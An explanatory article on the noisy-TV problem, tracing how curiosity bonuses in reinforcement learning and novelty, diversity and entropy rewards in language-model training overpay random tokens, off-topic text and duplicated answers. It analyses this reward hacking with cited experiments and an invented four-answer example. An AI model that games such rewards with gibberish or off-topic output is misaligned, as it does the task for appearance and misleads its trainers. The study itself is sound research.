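# The noisy-TV problem for novelty rewards on generated text

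## Curiosity rewards and the noisy television

The noisy-TV problem is a failure of learning systems that earn reward for encountering something new. The name comes from a thought experiment in which an agent earns reward whenever its surroundings surprise it, and one room of a building has a television showing static. Nobody can predict the next frame of static, so every frame is a surprise. The agent therefore earns more reward by watching the screen than by exploring the other rooms, even though it learns nothing from the static.

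Researchers first encountered the problem in programs that move through simulated worlds and video games. It now also applies to language models, because some training methods include a novelty reward, which is extra reward for output that differs from a specified set of earlier or parallel outputs. The reward is meant to make a model, for example, try several approaches to a mathematics problem or write stories that do not all resemble each other. But random characters, incoherent sentences and strings of rare words also differ from earlier output, and a model can produce any amount of them. Output that scores high on novelty but is useless for the task is called a degenerate solution.

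### Reinforcement learning and sparse reward

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error on a numerical score. In the standard vocabulary, which Yuan (2022), in *Intrinsically-Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, sets out, the learner is the agent and everything it interacts with is the environment. At each step the agent observes the state of the environment and takes an action. The environment moves to a new state and returns a reward. The policy is the rule that assigns a probability to each possible action in each state, and training adjusts the policy to raise the expected return, a sum of future rewards in which later ones count for less:

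Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²Rₜ₊₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At 0 only the next reward matters, and near 1 distant rewards matter almost as much as immediate ones.

This works well when rewards come often, like the running score in a video game, but badly when they are sparse. An agent rewarded only at the exit of a maze has nothing to learn from until it gets there. Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, gave this difficulty as their reason for looking beyond the environment's own rewards. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, tested an agent in a three-dimensional maze of nine rooms, starting it in the room farthest from the goal. The agent could move forward, turn 15 degrees left or right, or do nothing. It received a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and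 0 for everything else. With only this reward to learn from, it did not find the goal in any trial.

The usual remedy is an exploration bonus, which the agent earns for reaching unfamiliar states whether or not they bring it closer to the goal. The total reward becomes

rₜ = eₜ + β·iₜ

where eₜ is the reward from the environment (extrinsic reward), iₜ is the bonus (intrinsic reward), and β sets how much the bonus counts. The bonus pushes the agent into new rooms until it happens on the goal, and from then on the extrinsic reward can shape the policy. In the nine-room maze the bonus made all the difference: agents that had it typically learned to reach the goal every time.

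### Language models as agents

The same framework is used to train language models. The model is the policy, the state is the prompt plus the text so far, and an action is the choice of the next token (a word or a piece of one). In one common form of training, the model samples several answers to the same prompt, called a response group, and each answer gets a reward. This may be an outcome reward, which depends only on whether the final answer is correct, or the score of a reward model, a second model that has learned from human preferences to grade whole responses. The training algorithm compares each answer's reward with the group's average, then changes the model's weights to make the tokens of above-average answers more probable and those of below-average answers less probable.

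A KL penalty discourages the policy from moving its token probabilities away from those of a reference model, usually a frozen copy from before training. It is named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. The penalty is meant to keep the text close to ordinary language when optimizing the reward would move it away.

Rewards can be sparse here too. Suppose a group holds four answers and one is correct. The average score is 0.25, the correct answer scores 0.75 above it, and the update favours that answer. If all four are wrong, every score is 0, no answer beats the average, and the model learns nothing from the prompt. A novelty reward would break the tie, but since nothing else separates the answers, the update would favour whichever wrong answer is most unusual.

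### Three exploration bonuses

The oldest kind of bonus counts visits. If n(s) is the number of times the agent has been in state s, the bonus is a decreasing function of n(s). Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, give two forms from earlier work:

i = 1/n(s)  or  i = 1/√n(s)

The fourth visit to a room thus earns a quarter or a half of the reward for the first. Counting is simple when there are few states, but when each state is a camera image, most states occur at most once, so counts don't help measure novelty. Pseudo-counts reduce this problem by fitting a density model to past observations, so that a new image that closely resembles old ones gets a count above zero.

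The second bonus is prediction error. Alongside its policy, the agent trains a forward dynamics model, which predicts the next observation from the current one and the chosen action. The bonus is the surprisal of what then happens, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave it:

iₜ = −log p(φ(xₜ₊₁) | xₜ, aₜ)

Here xₜ is the observation, aₜ the action, and φ an encoding that turns an image into a shorter list of numbers. In practice Burda and colleagues used the squared distance between the predicted and the actual encoding, ‖f(xₜ, aₜ) − φ(xₜ₊₁)‖². A model makes its largest errors in situations it has rarely seen, so the bonus should be high in new places and fade as they become familiar. In their curiosity study, agents trained on this bonus alone, without seeing the game score, still scored higher than random play in 70% or 75% of the Atari games, depending on the encoding.

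Random network distillation (RND), the third bonus, also pays for error, but on an artificial question. It uses two neural networks. The target network f has random weights that never change. The predictor network f̂ trains on the agent's observations to imitate the target's output, and the bonus is its remaining error:

i(x) = ‖f̂(x) − f(x)‖²

The target's output is arbitrary but fixed for each image, and the predictor learns to match it only on images like those it has trained on. Burda and colleagues checked this on handwritten digits. They trained a predictor on a mixture of zeros and some other digit, varied the share of that other digit, and measured the error on unseen examples of it. The error fell as the number of training examples of that digit rose. On Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game on which most earlier methods had failed because its rewards are hundreds of steps apart, their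 best agent often found 22 of the 24 rooms in the first level.

RND's bonus lacks the plain meaning of a visit count. *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (2025) points out that the bonus is an unnormalised distance. The rate at which it shrinks over repeated visits is also not clearly defined, because it depends on how the predictor learns.

### Schmidhuber's statement of the problem

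Rewarding prediction error goes back to Jürgen Schmidhuber, then at the Technical University of Munich. In *A possibility for implementing curiosity and boredom in model-building neural controllers*, Schmidhuber (1991) proposed rewarding a controller whenever its world model's predictions were wrong. Boredom was supposed to follow automatically. As the world model trains on a surprising situation, its predictions there improve, the reward fades, and the controller turns to parts of the environment that the model cannot yet predict.

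*Curious Model-Building Control Systems* (Schmidhuber, 1991) described the flaw the same year. In an environment with real randomness, the controller will fixate on whatever is inherently unpredictable, because the world model keeps making errors there and the controller keeps earning reward, even though the model can't be expected to improve. The paper connected this to a second problem. Some parts of an environment follow rules that are merely hard to learn, and a reward for error gives the controller no reason to start with the easier parts. Schmidhuber proposed rewarding improvement in the predictions instead of their error.

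Schmidhuber later described the noisy screen in *Simple Algorithmic Principles of Discovery, Subjective Beauty, Selective Attention* (2007), where he compared it with a dark room. An agent that always stays in the dark has a perfectly predictable and boring life. An agent in front of a screen of white noise receives data that it can neither predict nor compress, which is just as uninteresting. Rewarding predictability leads an agent to the dark room, while rewarding surprise leads it to the screen.

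### The television in the maze

The television was only a thought experiment for a long time before Burda and colleagues built one. They had not noticed the effect in their games, so they went back to the nine-room maze, added a television, and gave the agent an extra action that switched the set to a random channel. Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues (2021), in *Escaping Stochastic Traps with Aleatoric Mapping Agents*, later described this as giving the agent a remote control.

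The remote control matters because it gets around an existing defence against noise. Inverse dynamics features, one of the two encodings in the experiment, come from a network trained to predict the agent's action from the views before and after it. The network does not need details that the agent cannot influence for this task, so static on a distant screen should drop out of the encoding, along with the bonus for it. A channel change made with the remote stays in the encoding because the agent caused it, even though the agent could not choose which channel came up.

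The television drastically slowed learning with both encodings (inverse dynamics features and a plain random network), but some agents still learned to reach the goal consistently in long enough runs. In this experiment, the agent still had a real goal to find.

Mavor-Parker and colleagues found a naturally occurring noisy-TV problem in Bank Heist, an Atari game in which the player drives a getaway car through mazes, robs banks and drops dynamite to destroy police cars. Each time the car leaves a maze and comes back, the banks reappear in random places. An agent with inverse dynamics features and only a curiosity reward kept driving in and out of the maze and dropping dynamite, because its model could predict neither the explosions nor the banks. The game score rose because banks sometimes reappeared on top of the car, so the score alone would have made this behavior look like success. But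 the share of the maze that the car covered fell sharply.

### Uncertainty that data removes, and uncertainty that stays

Two kinds of uncertainty explain the trap. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, and more data reduces it. For example, a visitor to a new city can learn where a street leads by walking down it. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the process itself, and no amount of data removes it, so a gambler who has watched a roulette wheel for a year still cannot predict the next number.

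An exploration bonus should pay for epistemic uncertainty only. The trouble is that prediction error mixes the two. Mavor-Parker and colleagues use a standard decomposition of the expected squared error to make this plain:

total error = noise + bias² + variance

Noise is the spread of the outcomes around their true average. Bias is the distance between the model's typical prediction and that average, and variance is how much the prediction depends on the particular data the model has seen. A useful bonus would track the variance, which falls with more experience. The agent observes only the total error, which can be large because of noise alone.

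For example, an agent can watch either repeated flips of a fair coin or a light that alternates strictly between red and green. The agent's bonus is the surprisal in bits, −log₂ p, where p is the probability its model gave to the outcome.

A model of the coin that is perfect from the start gives heads and tails a probability of ½ each, so the reward for every flip is −log₂ ½ = 1 bit. No better model exists, so the reward stays at 1 bit forever.

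Suppose the model starts with no data on the light and estimates the chance of a colour change from what it has observed. After n changes in n looks, Laplace's rule of succession gives the next change a probability of (n + 1)/(n + 2), so the reward for the next look is log₂((n + 2)/(n + 1)) bits. Over the first N looks, the fractions cancel and the rewards sum to log₂(N + 1) bits.

| Looks so far | Next look at the light pays | Total from the light | Next flip of the coin pays | Total from the coin |
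|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| 1 | 0.58 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 15 | 0.09 | 4 | 1 | 15 |
| 1,023 | 0.001 | 10 | 1 | 1,023 |

The light follows a pattern that the model can learn, and once the model has learned it, the reward disappears. The coin can't be predicted, so it gives the same reward on every flip. An agent that maximises prediction error will therefore look at the light once or twice and spend the rest of its time watching the coin.

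Burda and colleagues note that with a perfect model, the expected bonus equals the entropy of the transition, so the agent goes wherever entropy is highest. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten gives an average bonus of 0.47 bits per flip, less than a fair coin gives. A television with a thousand equally likely channels gives almost 10 bits each time the channel changes. A deterministic process has the same effect if the model is too weak to learn its rules, or if the agent cannot see the information needed to predict it.

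Visit counts behave differently in this example. A coin has only two faces, so after a thousand flips the agent has seen each about five hundred times, and a bonus of 1/√n has dropped to about 0.04. But frames of static never repeat, so every frame has a count of one and the bonus never falls.

### Random network distillation in front of the television

Burda and colleagues designed RND with the noisy television in mind. They listed four reasons why a predictor may be wrong: it has seen too little similar data, the thing it predicts is random, it lacks information or capacity, or its training has failed to find the best solution. Only the first signals novelty. A forward dynamics model suffers from the second whenever the next observation is random. RND instead predicts the target network's output on the agent's current image, and that output is a deterministic function of the image. The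 designers can also give the predictor enough capacity to represent the target, which deals with the third reason.

The argument holds for a coin. There are only two images, so the predictor learns the target's output for each and the bonus disappears. The argument is much weaker for static. Each frame is an image the predictor has never seen, and its error comes from a lack of similar data, which is what RND is built to reward. The randomness is now in the predictor's input rather than in the output it has to predict. The bonus can fade only if the predictor learns to imitate the target on static in general, but the digit experiment was evidence for RND precisely because it showed that a predictor does not readily generalise to unfamiliar images.

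Le, Do and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Beyond Surprise*. Their agent received a reward of 1 for finding a red box in a three-dimensional maze with a random layout. Besides turning and walking, it could choose to watch television at any moment, wherever it was. Watching replaced its view with a fresh image of white noise, so the number of channels was in effect infinite. They compared the RND bonus at seven moments of an episode, two showing static, three ordinary wall and two the red box, and the bonus was highest for static. Over 4 million training steps and five runs, RND did not beat training without a bonus, which reached an average return of about 0.85.

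Le and colleagues were promoting their own method, a memory that lowers the bonus for familiar kinds of surprise, and it did about 25% better than RND. That is some reason for caution, but they had tuned the shared training settings on RND first, and the comparison with plain training does not depend on their method. Even with the memory, static still produced the highest bonus. They explain RND's failure by arguing that the predictor could in principle learn the target's behaviour on noise, but would need a great many samples because the target is a complicated function.

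Whether RND gets caught seems to depend on how many different images the trap contains. Mavor-Parker and colleagues added an action to Super Mario Bros. and Space Invaders that replaced the next game frame with tiled photographs from a large image collection. Without the extra action, RND did better than simple prediction of the next frame's pixels. With it, RND got caught, and they suggest that it remains vulnerable whenever a trap holds many novel states. Text has many such states. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a language model can write about 10⁴⁷ different strings of ten tokens, nearly all of them nonsense, and its policy determines which ones appear.

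A more recent experiment found a similar effect, though the evidence is less clear. In *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, Hou, An and Du (2025) used a simple task in which a car must build up momentum to climb a hill. They divided its possible positions and speeds into 100 cells and counted how many each method visited. Then they added a control that, when the agent activated it, froze the car and returned random numbers in place of the true observation. RND's coverage fell from 45.5% to 28.0%. Attraction to noise need not explain all of that drop, since a frozen car explores nothing even if the agent activates the control by accident, and results varied widely across the five runs per method. Coverage with inverse dynamics features fell further, from 90.9% to 12.8%. These features were meant to ignore whatever the agent cannot influence, but here again the agent triggered the noise itself.

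## Which texts each measure of novelty overpays

### What carries over from the television

A language model that writes an answer works in a simpler environment than an agent in a maze. As Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, point out, the step from one state to the next is deterministic, because the new state is just the old text with the chosen token at the end. A forward dynamics model would predict that step correctly every time, so a curiosity bonus based on its error would always be zero. (A model that calls a search engine or talks to a person does meet events it cannot predict, but plain text generation involves none.)

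In text generation, all the randomness comes from the policy. A language model can produce noise by spreading probability over many tokens, whereas the agent in the maze needed a television to produce it. Novelty rewards for text therefore score either the choice of tokens or how much the finished text differs from other texts.

Static causes trouble for such rewards because it is irreducibly random and because it supplies an almost endless number of distinct but worthless items. These two properties can occur separately, though random tokens have both. The coin in the earlier example is random but has few outcomes, so visit counts can cope with it. A program that prints the whole numbers in order is not random, and a predictor could learn its rule, but it never prints the same line twice, so a bonus of 1/√n rewards every line in full. A language model could exploit a count-based bonus in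 the same way by ending each answer with a new serial number.

Novelty also depends on what a text is compared with. In *How much do language models copy from their training data?*, McCoy, Smolensky and colleagues (2021) call a text novel if it differs from the training data, and a model's outputs diverse if they differ from each other. By these definitions, a model that keeps repeating one new sentence produces text that is novel but not diverse. Novelty rewards usually compare a text with the model's own outputs.

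### Surprisal

The surprisal of a text y written in answer to a prompt x is the sum of the surprisals of its tokens:

s(y) = −Σₜ log₂ p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Dividing by the number of tokens gives the average in bits per token, and 2 raised to that average is the perplexity.

The text that scores highest depends on which model supplies the probabilities p. If a frozen reference model supplies them, the least probable token at each step scores highest. The probabilities of V possible tokens average 1/V, so the least probable token has a surprisal of at least log₂ V bits. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, that is about 17.2 bits, while ordinary prose averages only a few bits per token under a good model. A policy that has learned which tokens the reference model finds least likely can earn this reward without any randomness.

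Random tokens earn nearly as much without any learning. If a policy picks uniformly from the vocabulary, the average surprisal of its choice is

−(1/V) Σᵥ log₂ p(v) ≥ log₂ V

because an average of logarithms cannot exceed the logarithm of the average. So random tokens cost at least 17.2 bits each on average, whatever the reference model has learned.

If the score uses the policy's own probabilities, the average surprisal is the policy's entropy, which is highest when all tokens are equally likely, again at 17.2 bits. A rare token that the policy writes with certainty now scores zero, since −log₂ 1 = 0, so the policy is rewarded for choosing tokens randomly.

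A reward based on total surprisal is also too high for long texts. A hundred ordinary tokens at 2 bits each total 200 bits, about as much as twelve random tokens.

### Word overlap

An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words or tokens. The simplest measure based on n-grams is the share that are different from each other:

distinct-n = number of different n-grams / total number of n-grams

Its maximum is 1, which any text reaches if it never repeats an n-gram. Random tokens almost never do.

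Self-BLEU compares a text with other outputs of the same model. It builds on BLEU, a score for machine translation that measures how many n-grams a translation shares with human reference translations. Leaving out BLEU's averaging and its correction for length, the core of the measure is

overlapₙ(y) = n-grams of y that occur in the other outputs / all n-grams of y

The novelty reward is the negative of this overlap, or one minus it. *Curiosity-Driven Red-Teaming for Large Language Models* (Hong, Shenfeld et al., 2024) sums negative Self-BLEU over several values of n, comparing each new text with everything the model has written so far in training.

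Any text that shares no n-gram with the record gets the maximum score. This includes random tokens, misspelled words, text in another language and, for n of 2 or more, familiar words in scrambled order. A well-phrased new answer can also get the maximum while the record is short, so gibberish has no advantage at first. It gains one as the record grows, because good answers need common phrases such as "of the", and a long record will contain most of them. Random token pairs will still almost always be new, since even a record of a million different pairs covers only one in 22,500 of the pairs that 150,000 tokens can form.

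In *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation*, Zhang, Peng and Bollegala (2025) had GPT-4-turbo write sets of four sentences that each used a few given concepts, such as a dog, a couple and a park. When they shuffled the words within every sentence, diversity, measured as one minus Self-BLEU with n = 3, rose from 79.5 to 96.8 on a scale of 100.

They also had another model, GPT-4o, judge which of two sets was more diverse. Self-BLEU agreed with GPT-4o on 73.5% of pairs of well-written sets, but on only 27.6% of pairs of sets made up of scrambled or nonsensical sentences, which is well below chance. Part of this gap arises because they had told GPT-4o not to count nonsense as diversity. Human annotators agreed with GPT-4o 80.6% of the time, but they saw only well-written sets.

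### Distance between embeddings

An embedding is a vector that represents a text. An encoder network produces it, and texts with similar meanings are supposed to lie close together. The usual measure of closeness is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings:

cos(u, v) = u · v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The cosine similarity of two vectors, cos(u, v), is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Cosine distance is 1 − cos(u, v). Hong and colleagues use a second reward, the negative sum of a new text's cosine similarities to all earlier outputs.

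If û is the new text's embedding, scaled to length 1, and v̂₁, …, v̂ₘ are the earlier ones, this reward is

−Σᵢ cos(û, v̂ᵢ) = −û · (v̂₁ + … + v̂ₘ)

The reward is highest when û points directly away from the average of the earlier embeddings. The formula does not include the prompt, so if all the earlier outputs answered a question about gardening, the model can raise its reward by writing about something else.

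Another option is to score a whole group by the average distance between its members. *SD-E²* (2026), a method for training models to reason, does this for the different strategies within one answer. For k embeddings of length 1 whose sum is S, the average works out as

mean distance = (k² − ‖S‖²) / (k(k − 1))

The score depends only on the length of the sum. If a group of four answers consists of two identical copies at one point and two at the opposite point, the vectors cancel, S is zero, and the group gets 1.33, the highest possible score. Four unrelated answers at right angles to each other get only 1.

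Embeddings of real texts seldom point in opposite directions, but duplicates can still outscore different answers at smaller angles. Two pairs of duplicates score 0.67 if the pairs are at right angles to each other, while four different answers with a similarity of 0.4 between any two score 0.6.

*Post-Training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses* (Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) reports this happening in training. The researchers asked a model to recommend a city to visit, with a short reason, and sampled 100 recommendations after training. With a reward for quality alone, the model kept recommending the same city. When they added a reward for average pairwise distance, two cities dominated.

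### The determinant of a similarity matrix

Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues prefer a measure that duplicates cannot inflate. It arranges the similarities between k answers in a matrix L, with Lᵢⱼ = cos(uᵢ, uⱼ), and takes the determinant. Geometrically, this is the squared volume of the solid that the vectors span. For two answers with similarity c it is

det L = 1 − c²

Two identical vectors span no volume, so a group containing any duplicate scores zero. The two pairs of duplicates above score 0, and the four different answers score 0.48. In the city experiment, the determinant produced the widest range of recommendations.

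The determinant reaches its maximum of 1 when all the embeddings are at right angles, which means the texts have nothing in common. Good answers to one prompt do have something in common, namely the subject. If every two of k answers have the same similarity c, the determinant is

det L = (1 − c)ᵏ⁻¹ (1 + (k − 1)c)

For four answers this gives 0.18 at a similarity of 0.6 and 0.95 at 0.1, so answers to four different questions can get about five times the reward of four answers to the question that was asked. A text adds most to the reward when it is unrelated to the others. Opposite vectors get no reward, since 1 − c² is zero at c = −1 as well as at c = 1.

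Training usually uses the logarithm of the determinant, which falls to minus infinity when two answers are duplicates. Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues avoid this by adding 1 to each diagonal entry of the matrix. This also weakens the penalty for repetition. A pair of answers scores 1.10 if they are duplicates and 1.39 if they are unrelated.

*Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (Su, Wegmann and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 such measures on collections of 10,000 items. The collections varied in the number of topics, how evenly the items were spread over them, and how unrelated the topics were, and the tests checked whether each measure ranked the collections correctly. Average pairwise distance did worse than several other measures on all three, and the paper advises against using it. The log-determinant perfectly ranked collections of simulated vectors by how unrelated their topics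 were (a correlation of 1.00), but the correlation was only 0.24 on sentences from Wikipedia.

A response group is far smaller than 10,000 items, so these results may not transfer directly. The test also contained no gibberish. A measure that correctly ranks collections by how unrelated their topics are would not be enough for a novelty reward, because it would give the highest rewards to answers that have drifted onto different subjects.

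### Four answers to one prompt

A small invented example puts the measures side by side. The prompt is "Suggest something to do on a rainy afternoon", and the record holds two earlier answers, "Stay at home and read a good book" and "Stay in and watch a good film". The model now gives four answers of eight words each:

- **Ordinary:** "Stay in and read a good old book."
- **Unusual but good:** "Walk to the river and watch it rise."
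- **Fluent but off-topic:** "The treaty ended a long war in Europe."
- **Random tokens:** "plinth usk Jordan ); oxide vert 88 lamb"

The n-gram scores are based on counts of word pairs, and each item in the random answer counts as a word. "New pairs" is the share of an answer's seven word pairs that do not occur in the record. The assumed average surprisal under a frozen reference model is 2 bits per token for the ordinary answer, 5 for the unusual one and 6 for the off-topic one. The random answer gets the 17.2 bits derived above. The similarity column gives each answer's assumed cosine similarity to each of the two earlier answers, and the last two columns are calculated from it. The determinant is calculated for the answer and one earlier answer.

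| Answer | Surprisal per token | Distinct-2 | New pairs | Assumed similarity | Cosine distance | Determinant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2 bits | 1.00 | 0.29 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.19 |
| Unusual but good | 5 bits | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.64 |
| Fluent but off-topic | 6 bits | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.99 |
| Random tokens | 17.2 bits | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.96 |

Distinct-2 gives every answer the same score because none of them repeats a bigram. Every other measure scores the unusual good answer above the ordinary one, as its designers intended, but scores a useless answer higher still. Surprisal scores the random tokens more than three times as high as the good answer, while the embedding measures give their highest scores to the sentence about the treaty.

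The similarity of 0.2 for the random tokens is the least certain number in the table. If it were 0.7, their cosine distance would be 0.3 and their determinant 0.51, both lower than for the unusual good answer. Whether embedding rewards are too high for gibberish therefore depends on where encoders place it in embedding space.

### Where random strings lie in embedding space

Similarity measurements differ a great deal between encoders. *Benchmarking LLM powered Chatbots* (2023) compared real answers with random words and found a cosine similarity of about 0 with Sentence Transformers and about 0.5 with Universal Sentence Encoder. A novelty reward equal to cosine distance would therefore be about 1 for random words with the first encoder and about 0.5 with the second.

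Informal evidence from one encoder suggests that random strings lie about as far from each other as other texts do. In *Some questions about text-embedding-ada-002's embedding*, a 2023 discussion on OpenAI's developer forum, a user embedded ten pairs of strings made of a few random tokens and found similarities between 0.69 and 0.76. Another user had found hardly any texts, sensible or not, with a similarity below about 0.7 in this encoder, so the random pairs were near the bottom of its usual range.

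Participants traced the narrow range to a few dominant directions in the vectors. *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (2026) studied this property in nineteen encoders. Cosine similarity worked worse than some alternatives when a few directions held most of the variation, but it was the best simple choice when the variation was evenly spread. The variation is evenly spread in the fine-tuned encoders that developers commonly use, so the high similarities in the older encoder are a poor guide to how these encoders behave.

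Another participant in the same discussion found that junk strings lay close to each other and away from sensible sentences, although someone else quickly produced a pair of junk strings with a similarity of only 0.49. If junk strings cluster like this, the first random answer would get a large novelty bonus and later ones would get less because they resemble it, much as if all gibberish shared a single visit count.

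Two studies suggest that random strings fall into several groups based on superficial features. *Signal in Noise* (2022) examined a model that reads words letter by letter and found that one cluster of random strings and invented words consisted of those ending in "s". *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures* (2025) used 2,048 random strings of 100 characters and found that the early and late layers of language models tended to match strings by their last few characters. If encoders for whole texts behave similarly, a policy could keep its gibberish novel by varying such details. Neither study measured the distance between random strings and good answers, so they don't show how large the bonus would be.

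For embedding rewards, fluent nonsense may be a bigger problem than scrambled text. In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, shuffling the words raised the average cosine distance within a set only from 26.8 to 27.6 on a scale of 100. Grammatical sentences that used the required concepts but made no sense raised it to 42.0. Shuffled sentences keep the original words, so this result does not show how random tokens would score.

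Some individual tokens also distort the measurement. In *Sticking to the Mean*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) found 868 "sticky tokens" in 40 encoders, many of them unused vocabulary entries or fragments of words. When they repeatedly inserted one into a sentence, the sentence's similarity to others moved towards a fixed value, about 0.8 in one encoder, regardless of meaning. Adding a few such tokens to a near copy of an earlier answer could therefore lower its similarity from close to 1 and make it look more novel.

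Optimisation can also move gibberish in embedding space. *NONSENSE* (Gupta, 2026) reports that meaningless strings tuned only for similarity to a search query often scored closer to it than the most relevant real passage, while untuned random strings almost never did. Gupta tuned for closeness, whereas a novelty reward increases with distance. But training a policy is also optimisation, so the position of untuned random strings may be a poor guide to the position of the nonsense a trained policy would write.

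### Novel phrases and good phrases

Text can become more novel as its quality falls, even when nobody has trained the model to seek novelty. McCoy and colleagues showed this in 2021 with RAVEN, a set of tests for how much models copy. For each word, they found the shortest n-gram ending there that had not occurred in the training data or earlier in the text. They then averaged the lengths of these n-grams, capping each at 5, so a lower average means more novel text. When they changed how they sampled words from the models, for example by raising the temperature, which makes unlikely words more probable, every change that increased novelty lowered quality.

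They used low perplexity under another language model as a stand-in for quality. This partly builds in the trade-off between novelty and quality, since unusual text tends to have high perplexity even when it is good. Despite the trade-off, GPT-2 reached roughly human levels of novelty with the right sampling method. Its average n-gram length was 4.41 and its perplexity was 93.7, compared with 4.47 and 89.4 for human text.

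In *Death of the Novel(ty)*, Saakyan, Kim and colleagues (2025) recruited 26 professional writers to judge phrases in short passages of fiction, some from the *New Yorker* and others by language models, mostly OLMo and its successor OLMo-2. Both models' training data is public, so the researchers could calculate how rare each phrase was in it. The writers marked whether each phrase made sense by itself, made sense in context, and seemed original. A phrase counted as creative if it met all three conditions.

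In 8,618 judgments, an increase of one standard deviation in a phrase's rarity almost doubled the odds that it would count as creative. But about 91% of the judgments on the most novel quarter of phrases were negative. Writers found only 8% of all phrases out of place in their context, so most of the rare ones must have been sensible but unremarkable. An n-gram reward would also overvalue these phrases.

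In the human passages, rare phrases made sense in context as often as common ones, but in the passages by OLMo and OLMo-2, the rarer a phrase was, the less likely it was to make sense. The effect was stronger for OLMo-2, the newer and larger model. A novelty reward would push a model towards these rare phrases.

It would also miss good writing made from common words. About a quarter of the phrases that at least one writer found creative were less rare than average. One of them, from a human author, was "Even when you're here, you're not here".

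## Entropy and surprise bonuses that favour meaningless tokens

### Entropy collapse and the bonus against it

Training a language model for correct answers tends to narrow its choice of words, which researchers call entropy collapse. Each update raises the probability of the tokens in above-average answers, and most of those tokens were already the model's top choice. In *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025) tested this by training a model only on answers that were average or better, and its entropy ended lower than in any of their other runs. A collapsed model gives nearly the same answer every time, so there is nothing to compare within a response group.

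Shen (2025), in *On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms*, proved for a simplified policy that the gradient of the expected reward is at most twice the entropy. When the entropy is close to zero, the reward can therefore barely change the model.

The traditional remedy is an entropy bonus. The entropy of the next-token distribution π at position t is

Hₜ = −Σᵥ π(v) log π(v)

where v runs over the whole vocabulary. Training then maximises the usual objective plus β times the average of Hₜ over the answer, and the coefficient β sets the strength of the bonus. An entropy bonus does not compare an answer with other answers, but it pays for the same thing as a surprisal reward based on the policy's own probabilities. It has a good record in robotics and games, where an agent may have only ten or so actions to choose from.

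### How the text falls apart

With a large vocabulary, the easiest way to raise entropy is to give a little probability to every useless token. Suppose a model gives one sensible word a probability of 0.9 and another 0.1, for an entropy of 0.47 bits. Making the two words equally likely raises the entropy to 1 bit, the maximum for two words. Keeping their nine-to-one ratio but spreading a tenth of the total probability evenly over 150,000 useless tokens raises it to 2.61 bits, a gain about four times as large. The model then samples a useless token about one time in ten, even though each has a probability below one in a million.

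Training reaches this state gradually. A network computes a score for each token, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities. The entropy bonus pushes the logit of token v in proportion to

π(v) · (−log π(v) − H)

The bonus pushes up any token whose surprisal exceeds the entropy. The push is weak for very rare tokens because their probability π(v) is tiny, but it grows as π(v) increases. This may explain why a bonus can look harmless for many steps before entropy suddenly shoots up (an "entropy explosion").

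Even a small leak matters in a long answer. Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *TRE*, call the danger cumulative tail risk, the tail being the many tokens with very low probability. If a fraction ε of the probability has leaked to invalid tokens at every position, the chance that an answer of T tokens contains none of them is (1 − ε)ᵀ:

| Leak per token | 100 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
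|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 0.001 | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 0.01 | 37% | 0.004% | practically 0% |

A leak of 0.001 leaves 37% of 1,000-token answers without a meaningless token, but only about one in 22,000 answers of 10,000 tokens. The formula overstates the damage where a model can recover from a stray token, but it assumes that the leak stays constant, so it understates the damage where one bad token makes the next more likely. The model has seen few texts that continue sensibly after a meaningless token, so its next prediction is likely to be less certain, with more probability on other meaningless tokens.

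Jiang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Entropy Regularization in Large Reasoning Models*, suspect that such a chain reaction caused an entropy explosion they observed. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a seven-billion-parameter mathematics model, with an outcome reward and an entropy bonus with a coefficient of 0.005. The entropy had exploded by step 40. They then gave the model a problem from the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, and examined the probability distribution for its first token. A few sensible openings had held nearly all the probability before training, but after the entropy exploded the distribution was almost uniform over the vocabulary, with many meaningless tokens ranked near the top.

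The rest of the answer was largely meaningless, with high entropy at almost every token. In the original model, entropy was high at only a few tokens, often words such as "To" or "Then" that start a step of reasoning. Jiang and colleagues looked this closely at only a handful of problems, but found the same pattern in each. With a coefficient of 0.001, the entropy did not explode.

The outcome reward should have discouraged gibberish, but it provides no training signal when all eight answers to a problem are wrong. Only the entropy bonus then changes the weights. A KL penalty might have kept the text closer to ordinary language, but Jiang and colleagues had removed it.

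### What longer answers do to the bonus

Huang and colleagues tested their explanation by varying the maximum answer length. One of their tasks was Countdown, in which a model must combine given numbers into an equation that reaches a target. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a general model with 1.5 billion parameters, using entropy bonuses of several strengths, and compared each run with one that had no bonus.

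With a bonus coefficient of 0.01, accuracy was 30.0 percentage points lower than without a bonus even when answers were limited to 32 tokens, and 64.1 points lower when the limit was 512. The model without a bonus scored 64.12% at the 512-token limit, so the bonus reduced accuracy almost to zero. The larger drop does not prove that length made the bonus more harmful, because the model without a bonus scored lower at 32 tokens and its accuracy had less room to fall.

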